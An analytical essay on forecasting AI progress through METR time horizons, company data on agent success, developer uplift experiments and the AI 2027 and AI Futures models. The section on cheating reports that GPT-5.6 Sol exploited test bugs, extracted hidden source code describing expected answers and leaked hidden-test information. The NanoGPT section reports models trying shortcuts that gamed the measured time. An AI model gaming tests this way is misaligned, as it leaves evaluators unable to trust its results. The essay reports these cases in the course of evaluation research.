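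Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons comes from the shape of the fitted curve. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR tested this by refitting the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to just over two hours. That raised the 80% horizon from roughly one eleventh of the 50% horizon to between a fifth and a quarter. Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's fitting procedure also made all the curves slightly too flat.

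Another part comes from differences between tasks of the same length. Ord's model treats them as equally hard, but GPT-5 always passed some two-hour tasks and always failed others. A curve that averages over easy and hard tasks falls less steeply than the curve for any one of them. A low ratio may therefore mean that an agent is dependable at some kinds of work and consistently fails at others, rather than that it is erratic. An employer could work around that by choosing which tasks to give it.

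The choice of curve matters a great deal at high reliability. For an agent with Mythos Preview's 50% and 80% horizons, METR's formula implies a 99% horizon of less than 4 minutes, while Ord's gives 14 minutes from the same 50% horizon. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. It expects 99% horizons to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at similar rates. If that is right, requiring more reliability delays every forecast date by the time it takes for a fixed number of doublings.

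### Which parts of the measurement hold up

The longest tasks have the weakest data. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR had usable human times for only five and relied on estimates for the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of tasks in the whole suite lack valid timings. In METR's analysis, four out of five estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. The highest estimates are probably too high, since tasks whose length is overestimated are more likely to rank among the longest. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

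A strong agent also passes most of the hard tasks, which leaves few failures from which to estimate its limit. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. A handful of tasks can move the estimate within that range. When METR left out the tasks it had published, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning problems in which the agent must optimize a program. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the published tasks, and METR thought the high scores looked legitimate.

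Estimates of how fast the horizons grow are much more stable than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, allowed for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that applies equally to all tasks shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, because the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

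The post *WeirdML time horizons* finds a similar pace on a separate set of machine-learning problems, with the horizon doubling every 4.8 months between 2023 and early 2026. But it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 38 hours, three times METR's figure. The post's author had language models estimate how long the problems would take people, so the agreement on pace is more informative than the 38-hour horizon.

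*How to game the METR plot* questions even the pace of growth. It argues that because METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves just one more task is almost bound to continue the straight line, and that METR mostly tests models it expects to do better than the last. This is a good reason to ignore small differences between successive models. It is a less convincing explanation for the growth from 4 minutes to 12 hours in three years, because agents had to pass whole groups of tasks that they used to fail.

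Nguyen and Fithian also replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. On this curve, tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which makes recent progress look stronger. On the horizons that Lee lists, agents took 21 months to get from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 minutes, mostly within the range where difficulty barely changes. Their horizon doubled about every six months in that period. They then took only 14 months to reach Opus 4.6's 12 hours, a doubling about every three and a half months. Even if Opus 4.6's horizon is at the bottom of its interval, the later pace would be a doubling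 about every five months.

Cheating can prevent METR from giving an agent a single horizon. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had run with the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. The horizon changed greatly depending on how METR detected and treated these attempts. METR thought the wording of its prompts could also affect how often models cheat. The problem may get worse as agents improve at finding bugs in software, because the same skill helps them find bugs in tests.

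Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too artificial for readers to infer much about jobs from the chart. They involve no other people or agents, few have limited resources or penalties for mistakes, and a program must be able to score them. METR acknowledges all of this and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Agents also have shorter horizons on company work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. These objections affect what a given horizon means more than how fast it grows. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains* (2025) reports similar exponential trends in other activities, including self-driving and computer use, but with very different horizons.

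### The November 2026 revision

METR published its new evaluation on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The evaluation adds much longer tasks and tasks that call for judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

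This result allows a rough check of the extrapolation from Mythos Preview. If the length of task an agent can finish doubles every four months from 16 hours, it reaches a 40-hour week in late September 2026. If it doubles every seven months, it gets there in late January 2027. An agent had reached 40 hours by November 20, so progress was faster than the seven-month trend and close to the four-month one. The two task suites differ and 16 hours was only a lower bound, so the check can't distinguish a four-month doubling time from a five-month one. If the length doubles every 3.6 months from 40 hours in November, it reaches a working month in July 2027 and a working year in July 2028, close to the dates in the table.

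Agents did much worse on tasks that need judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Agents also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. They are improving, though. Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar." There are too few judgment tasks to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends to remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to check.

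### Whether the trend should bend upward

All the dates so far assume a constant doubling time, but there are arguments that it will shrink. People have no fixed limit on the length of project they can finish, so an agent that could do any project a person can would have an infinite horizon. Steady doubling never reaches an infinite horizon, so the doublings must speed up if agents are ever to match people at every length. The skills needed for long projects may also overlap. Someone who can plan a six-month project, notice mistakes and recover from them already has most of the skills a one-year project requires, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may require learning something new. AI that speeds up AI research would also shorten the doubling time.

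Even a slight speed-up in the doublings has a large effect. Suppose the first doubling after Mythos Preview takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The 50% horizon would reach a working year in January 2028, seven months earlier than if every doubling took four months. The infinite series of doublings would take 40 months in total, so the horizon would become infinite in August 2029. The AI Futures Project's model depends heavily on an assumption of this kind.

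So far the data show a faster exponential more clearly than growth whose rate keeps rising. In March 2025 METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons since 2019 much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. In April 2026 Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML. Models solve the WeirdML problems without external tools, in a setup that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. Epoch AI warns that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change there. The pattern fits a one-time gain from reinforcement learning on work that a computer can check.

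If that is the explanation, the boost should fade, as Kokotajlo expected. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not appeared by the November revision, where the doubling time of 3.6 months still meant a tenfold increase a year. But the doubling time had not clearly shortened either, since METR's January figure for the period since 2024 was 89 days, just under three months.

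Longer tasks could also make each doubling harder. If an agent must work for weeks before anyone can score the result, its developers get few attempts to learn from, which is the problem behind Cotra's long-horizon anchor. Companies can avoid this problem if skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones, as they have so far for tasks of up to about a working week.

The new suite may not settle the question because most of its human times are estimates. If the estimators overestimate the length of the longest tasks more than that of the shorter ones, the line will bend upward even if agents improve at a steady pace.

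## How agents do on real work inside companies

Few tasks at a company come with complete instructions and a program that can score the result, as most of METR's tasks do. In September 2026 OpenAI published the first detailed record of how often agents finish the tasks its own researchers give them. Google DeepMind followed in October with a comparable chart, and OpenAI extended its record in November. In these records, the tasks agents can finish are much shorter than the ones they can finish in METR's suite. If that gap is constant, it delays every forecast date by a fixed amount, but if it is growing, agents are improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks, and the dates move back much further.

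### What OpenAI and Google recorded

OpenAI uses an AI agent to classify its researchers' sessions with coding agents. It groups tasks by the estimated time a person would need and counts how many succeed, leaving out those with an uncertain outcome. This probably inflates the success rates, because agents tend to do worst on work that is hard to judge. The rates generally rose between January and July, but people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours.

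The November update gives the share of tasks that agents finished on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could finish at the same level of success had more than doubled in seven months.

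The tasks had changed too. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may reflect which tasks researchers choose to delegate. Agents worked eleven times as many hours per researcher in October as in May, so researchers probably wouldn't have given them much of October's work in spring. The figures overstate the improvement if researchers had learned what agents are good at, but understate it if they had started handing over harder tasks of the same length.

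Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI published some of the figures below, and the rest come from two news accounts of its update: TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories may overlap.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
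|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing the code that runs models for users | 25% |

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents working alone fail most tasks of four to eight hours, so the intern's successes on longer tasks presumably depend on human direction or are exceptions. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

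OpenAI also asked research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computation. The first question resembles the definition of the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. The 40% answer suggests that the agents were still well short of that, although the question covered whole teams and only three months. Infobae reports that in another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. Researchers still credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pretraining researchers developed ideas in conversation with the company's agent, Codex.

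At Google, agents have taken over less of the work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for its October model, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some components are becoming automated. The finding draws on a survey of 12 senior staff, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI writes more than 75% of the company's production code, but people still edit about 88% of changes. The share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that staff delegated entirely to agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. If the odds of full delegation kept growing at that rate, the share would pass half around May 2028. People would still choose research directions, design experiments and work out why a training run had gone wrong.

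### Naam's argument and the size of the gap

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used the companies' charts to work out that agents finish 80% of tasks that are about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for failures that may not be the agent's fault, such as those caused by ambiguous instructions, unsolvable tasks and broken tools.

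Naam estimated the latest models' 80% horizons on METR's scale from their Epoch Capabilities Index scores, counting about five points as one doubling. The estimates were roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its internal figure, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times its internal figure. The original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

Exponential growth makes up even large fixed ratios like these fairly quickly. A 33-fold gap takes about five doublings to close. The table shows how different gaps would change when agents reach an 80% horizon of a working year, starting from Claude Mythos Preview's 3 hours in April 2026 and assuming the gap stays constant.

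| Gap between METR's tasks and company work | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| None | May 2029 | October 2031 |
| 3-fold | December 2029 | September 2032 |
| 33-fold | February 2031 | September 2034 |
| 41-fold | March 2031 | November 2034 |

The 3-fold row comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who estimated in spring 2026 that agents' horizon on randomly selected tasks at AI companies was two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. The disagreement with Naam may be smaller than it looks, because OpenAI's and Google's estimates may reflect the speed of their own staff, who could be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. A tenfold difference would leave only a three- or fourfold gap to explain.

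That would reconcile the two estimates, but the delay would still apply to forecasts of when agents can replace those staff. It also means that the corrections for expert speed and company work largely overlap, so a forecaster who has already made the first shouldn't add the full delay for the second.

Greenblatt also found a gap in the opposite direction, on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. Agents' 50% horizon on these tasks seemed to be around 20 times as long as on METR's suite, and as of March 1 it was somewhere between a month and several years. An agent can write its own tests, run them, fix what fails and repeat this until the budget runs out. A bad decision rarely matters because the next round of tests exposes it. On two projects that might take a person 3 to 30 years, Greenblatt's agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though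 the code was poor.

Agents made much less progress when Greenblatt asked them to improve an AI method that people had already optimized well. They achieved as much as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They struggled to find good ideas and decide which to pursue, and they spent most of their time on small adjustments.

Most AI research is closer to this second kind of work, since experiments are expensive and interpreting them takes judgment. Greenblatt still raised his estimate of the chance that AI research and development will be fully automated by the end of 2028, from about 15% to slightly below 30%. He did so partly because agents had turned out more capable than expected, and partly because very strong performance on easily checked work might speed up the rest.

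### Whether the gap is growing

Naam's more important claim is that agents' performance on real work is falling further behind their performance on benchmarks. The length of tasks that OpenAI's agents could finish with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. Yet OpenAI's models were improving on benchmarks at a normal pace or faster. The company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, compared with 14 in Epoch AI's estimate since late 2024. By Naam's rule of five points per doubling, the task length should have doubled in less than four months.

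The four percentages that OpenAI published for March and October allow a rough check. Treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and fitting METR's formula to each month, gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The length of tasks that agents can complete with 50% success is growing almost as fast on OpenAI's work as on benchmarks. If that pace continued, it would reach a working year in late 2030. The length they can complete with 80% success has barely grown, and at its current pace it would reach a working year in 2046.

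Small changes in the data can move the 2046 date a long way, because the fitted curve has to extend from tasks of several hours down to tasks of 15 minutes. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper. The 80% horizon would then be 24 minutes, and the projected date for tasks that take a working year would move to 2034. Naam used more of OpenAI's record, but June to October is long enough for only about one doubling on the benchmark trend.

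The 80% horizon may lag because agents do much worse at some kinds of task than at others. If agents always failed at a quarter of a company's tasks, they couldn't reach 80% success at any task length, however good they became at the rest. The 50% horizon could still keep doubling. OpenAI's success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for some kinds of coding suggest a milder version of this. The 80% horizon is the more relevant measure for someone who wants to hand over a whole job.

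Some of those failures may come from the assignment itself. If 10% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible as stated, leaving them out would raise the October 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 26 and the 50% horizon from 2.2 hours to 3. Both increases are less than a doubling, so Naam seems right that such corrections don't close the gap. A skilled person given the same one-line request might also fail or come back with a question, but neither company's figures show how often.

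Greenblatt saw no sign in spring that the gap between agents' performance on company tasks and on METR's was growing rapidly, but thought their judgment was improving substantially more slowly than their general ability. Greenblatt suspected that judgment outside the areas reinforcement learning targets comes mainly from pretraining, which advances perhaps two or three times more slowly than AI overall. If so, and if judgment is what limits agents on company work, their horizon on that work might double every eight to twelve months instead of every four. Starting from Naam's 16 minutes in October 2026, the horizon would reach a working year at 80% success between 2035 and 2039.

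### Grading the work by hand

Success rates compiled by a classifier can't show whether an employer would accept the work. In a trial published in July 2026, agents produced two AI research papers, and the researchers who judged them rejected both unambiguously. The agents could do the engineering but struggled with other critical parts of the research.

The agents misjudged how good research has to be to deserve publication, which is a serious problem for an agent that is supposed to check its own work. They also responded uncreatively to flaws in the research design, had trouble backing out of dead ends, kept poor track of their resources and strayed from their instructions. A second model with a different scaffold failed in the same ways.

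An employer may save little time if someone has to check and repair every report, even when the engineering is sound. The result is evidence against very early dates for unsupervised research, but two papers aren't enough to establish how fast agents are approaching the standard.

### Whether agents make people faster

An agent that can't do the whole job may still speed up the person who does it. Forecasts in which AI accelerates its own development depend on this speedup, and METR has tried to measure it with randomized experiments. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each one. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The best agent METR had measured at the time had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, so an agent could score respectably on METR's test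 suite without speeding up real work.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new recruits, it estimates a 4% cut, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. The time spent on each task was also hard to measure, because developers who used agents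 often worked on something else while they waited.

AI probably helps most with the people and tasks missing from the second experiment, so the true time savings were likely larger. But developers' reluctance to give up AI is weak evidence of how large they were, because METR's first study found that developers' own estimates of their speed-up can be quite unreliable. The early-2025 slowdown is no longer a good reason to assume that AI gives no speed-up, and the second experiment is too weak to support a large one. Neither result should move a forecast date by much. METR has since turned to other kinds of evidence, including an October 2026 assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic.

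### What agents achieve for the money

METR has also compared agents with people by cost. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and human workers would achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people on smaller budgets but less on larger ones. The budget covers human labor, running the AI and the computation for experiments, so an agent can't score well merely by running thousands of expensive trials.

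The test was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have set 82 records, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had a language model estimate the effort behind each record. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work per 1% improvement, most of it spent on ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, that work costs roughly $2,500. An agent that finds a 1% improvement and then gets stuck therefore has an expenditure horizon of about $2,500, even if it keeps spending.

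METR started six models from record 78 in a speed contest and let each spend up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports horizons between $0 and $3,300, while the whole contest took about $250,000 of human effort. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement beyond random noise, GPT-5.5 improved the time by about 1%, and Opus 4.8 improved it by about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer judged that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but considered most of them parameter tweaking. Several times, models tried shortcuts that would have improved the measured time but had no practical use.

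The expenditure horizon would have to double a little over six times to go from $3,300 to $250,000. If it doubled as fast as METR's time horizon, that would take about two years at four months per doubling, or more than three and a half years at seven months. But nobody has established how fast it grows. METR ran the test before the release of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the starting point was unusually hard to improve because people had already found most of the easy improvements. METR could better estimate when the horizon will reach $250,000 by repeating the test with newer models. If their expenditure horizons rise as fast as their time horizons, the gap is a fixed delay, even in research that people have already heavily optimized.

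## The AI 2027 scenario and the model that replaced it

Agents that speed up AI research help better agents arrive sooner, and those agents speed up the research further. A forecast with a constant doubling time leaves out this feedback. The AI Futures Project has tried to include it twice, first in the *AI 2027* scenario and its supporting calculations, and then in a larger model released in December 2025 and revised several times since.

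### A story set in 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In 2025 its agents take instructions like employees but bungle many of their tasks. During 2026 they take over much of the company's coding. By April 2027, according to the AI Futures Project's summary, OpenBrain has just built a "superhuman coder" and China has stolen a copy. Experiments now take much less time to program, AI soon takes over the research as well, and by the end of the year OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. In one of the story's two endings, AI kills everyone by the mid-2030s.

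Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that this pace matched Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By publication, that median had moved to 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The team left the story in 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it was the most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog and co-wrote the scenario, suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning events had about a one in five chance of moving at least that quickly.

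*comments on ai 2027* calls the scenario's title very odd because, if the AI 2027 team's own median forecasts were right, their warning would look false just before people needed it. A member of the team replied that 2027 was roughly the most likely year for each forecaster. This is a fair defense of the forecast, but it doesn't justify the title.

### The calculation behind the story

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a company would build a superhuman coder, a harder milestone than the Automated Coder. The system must run 30 agents for every human research engineer using 5% of the company's computation, and each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

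One of their two methods extended the trend in METR's time horizons. It started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years on METR's scale, while Nikola Jurkovic guessed six weeks. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant.

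Going from 15 minutes to ten working years takes 16.3 doublings. That would take 73 months at a constant pace, until spring 2031, or 37 months if each doubling is faster than the last, until spring 2028. These dates leave out the time needed to make the coder fast and cheap enough, and any help AI gives to AI research.

The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal showed in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the horizon on the second curve becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028, from any starting point. If agents in 2025 had only managed tasks of 15 billionths of a second, instead of 15 minutes, the curve would still have them reaching ten-year tasks only eight months later than it does now. titotal also doubted that moving to longer projects gets easier in this way, since an amateur can finish a week's job by following tutorials but a year's job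 takes someone with experience.

Replying for himself and Kokotajlo, Lifland said that several important factors have no good data and that estimating them is better than ignoring them. He acknowledged some mistakes, including a graph that didn't match a typical run of the model, and the group paid titotal $500 for pointing them out. He also said that without the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last, the model would still give superhuman coders more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

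The second method estimated when agents would reach the top scores on a benchmark of AI research engineering. It then added time for what the benchmark leaves out, such as working in huge codebases or without ready-made tests. Lifland's medians from the two methods were 2027 and 2028, and his corrections in May 2025 moved them to 2029 and 2030. His overall forecast had been 2030 from the start, partly because he expected the models to contain errors he didn't know about.

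Lifland and Jurkovic give an example in which AI halfway to the superhuman coder should have sped up progress by a factor of 1.87, but a bug in the code made the factor 3.06. They estimate that the bug brought the median forward by about nine months.

### Three stages of the new model

The AI Futures Model covers the path from current agents to superintelligence. It runs many simulations, each with different values for the uncertain parameters. The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of these values and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

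The first stage is the automation of coding. As effective compute grows, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve. The forecaster estimates the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, then uses METR's trend to find the effective compute at which AI can do all the coding. The speedup AI gives coders today helps determine the rest of the curve. The date of full coding automation depends mostly on the time horizon's current doubling time, whether later doublings get easier, and the horizon required.

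In December 2025 Kokotajlo required a horizon of three years at 80% success, and Lifland required about 125 years. The horizons are this long partly to allow for the difference between METR's tasks and a real job. In the earlier model, Lifland had treated six months of real work by the best people as equivalent to ten years on METR's scale. This 20-fold gap is smaller than the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps that Naam later found at OpenAI and Google.

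Faster coding doesn't speed up research to the same degree, because experiments also need computation. The model's estimates of the research speedup from unlimited coding labor range from twofold to about two-hundredfold. Adding coders who work in parallel also has diminishing returns. In the model, a hundred times as much parallel labor is equivalent to only a tenfold increase in speed.

In the second stage, AI improves at research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher. AI replaces the weakest researchers first, which makes little difference. The benefit grows quickly once AI's taste is better than almost everyone's. This stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher.

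In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves itself. The software efficiency S grows as

growth rate of S = research taste × experiment throughput / S^β

Experiment throughput is how quickly the company can run experiments with its coding labor and computation, and β measures how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. With Lifland's median estimates, β is 0.315, so each time software efficiency doubles, research effort must grow by 24% for the next doubling to take no longer. But the same doubling improves AI's research taste by only 19%. If nothing else improved, each doubling of the speedup from AI would take about 20% longer than the last.

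In 38% of the simulations, taste improves quickly enough for the doublings to get faster without more chips, though many economists would question whether this is possible. In the others, AI can still reach superintelligence as the company's computation grows, but more slowly. Lifland's median simulation took about five years to go from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. He himself estimated about two years, because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy.

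Research taste, the ability to choose experiments well, is the part of the model with the least evidence behind it. A reader commenting on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) questioned whether it is a general ability, arguing that people acquire it by watching many experiments and that it goes out of date as the field moves on. If so, a company short of computation for experiments would also have trouble training AI to choose them well, and the shortages of computation and taste would reinforce each other.

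### Why the dates first moved later

With every parameter at its median, Lifland's version of the old model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if doublings get shorter and in September 2028 if they don't. The new model put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes the five years between the first and last of these dates to four changes:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
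| Less help from AI before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computation and human staff | 1 year |
| Computation for experiments as a limit on research | 1 year |

The largest change corrected a mistake in how the old model treated software research. If AI permanently doubled research effort, the old model would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency, as though good ideas never became harder to find. The old model also exaggerated how much partly capable agents would help, and the bug accounted for about half of that exaggeration.

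The group says that these improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence about AI did. The revision is therefore weak evidence of how fast AI was progressing in 2025, but it shows that a forecast of this kind can be wrong by several years because of its equations alone.

Both forecasters then adjusted the new model's results. Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, to allow for unknown errors and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo kept the model's median of late 2029 but widened the range around it. He felt that the milestone couldn't be more than five years away.

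### From time horizons to coding uplift

The new model still depended heavily on assumptions about time horizons. When Kokotajlo assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take the same amount of time, instead of less time than the last, his date for the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. Readers of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* asked what a three-year horizon would mean in practice, and why automating most coding should require a horizon of 125 years.

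Another reader objected to the main argument that doublings will get shorter, which is that agents able to match people at every task length must have an infinite horizon. The reader argued that this is a fact about the measure and doesn't reduce the progress needed to build such an agent. Lifland answered that very long horizons would still be direct evidence that the Automated Coder had arrived.

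By August 2026 the group had found a measure it liked better. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the quantity they extrapolate is uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at the point when the Automated Coder arrives:

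doublings needed = log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) = log₂(19) = 4.25

At five months each, that takes a little over 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028 if the count starts in mid-August 2026.

It helps to think of uplift in terms of the work that remains for people. Suppose AI does a share f of the coding almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. The job then takes 1 − f as long as before, so

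uplift = 1/(1 − f) and uplift − 1 = f/(1 − f)

Uplift minus 1 is therefore the ratio of automated work to remaining work. At an uplift of 2 the ratio is one to one, and at 20 it is nineteen to one, with AI doing 95% of the work. If AI could never do the last 10% of the work, uplift could not exceed 10 however fast AI became at the rest, and the extrapolation would fail.

Nobody has measured any of the three inputs well. METR's second experiment with open-source developers suggests a current uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees estimated it at 4, which is probably too high. Greenblatt estimated 1.7 for AI research labor as a whole.

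The doubling time comes largely from the same surveys. Anthropic's employees had reported an uplift of 1.25 seven months earlier, so uplift minus 1 had risen twelvefold and was doubling about every two months. Claude Mythos Preview was well ahead of the company's long-term trend, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the growth was slower. The full model puts the required uplift at 32, but Kokotajlo lowered it to 20 because the model doesn't account for AI doing some coding tasks less efficiently than people.

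Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters:

| Input changed | New value | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | May 2028 |
| Uplift now | 1.04 | April 2030 |
| Uplift now | 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now | 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time | 10 months | March 2030 |
| Uplift required | 10 | December 2027 |
| Uplift required | 32 | September 2028 |
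| Uplift required | 100 | May 2029 |

Any single change moves the date by less than two years, whereas one parameter of the time-horizon version can move it by two decades. Combining several changes moves the date further than making one alone. Anthropic's uplift of 4 with a doubling time of 3.5 months gives May 2027. An uplift of 1.2, a doubling time of 10 months and a requirement of 32 give September 2032.

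The results are this stable partly because the simple version assumes the trend will continue. In the full model, growth in computation and staff can slow, which delays the Automated Coder. AI can also speed up research, and uplift grows faster as full automation approaches. With Kokotajlo's inputs, these accelerating effects outweigh the slowdown, and the full model's date is several months earlier than the simple version's.

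A third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The authors guess what the company's revenue would be when it has an Automated Coder and calculate when it would reach that figure. Kokotajlo's three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the authors concede that they may have unconsciously favored values that confirmed their existing views. The agreement would be stronger evidence if a different person had produced each estimate.

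### A simpler model from METR

Thomas Kwa of METR thought the AI Futures Model was too complicated and too sensitive to time horizons. Kwa counted 33 parameters in it and published an alternative with 8 in February 2026. The alternative's median date for the automation of 99% of AI research and development is 2032. It treats coding and research taste as a single kind of work, the last fraction of which AI never automates.

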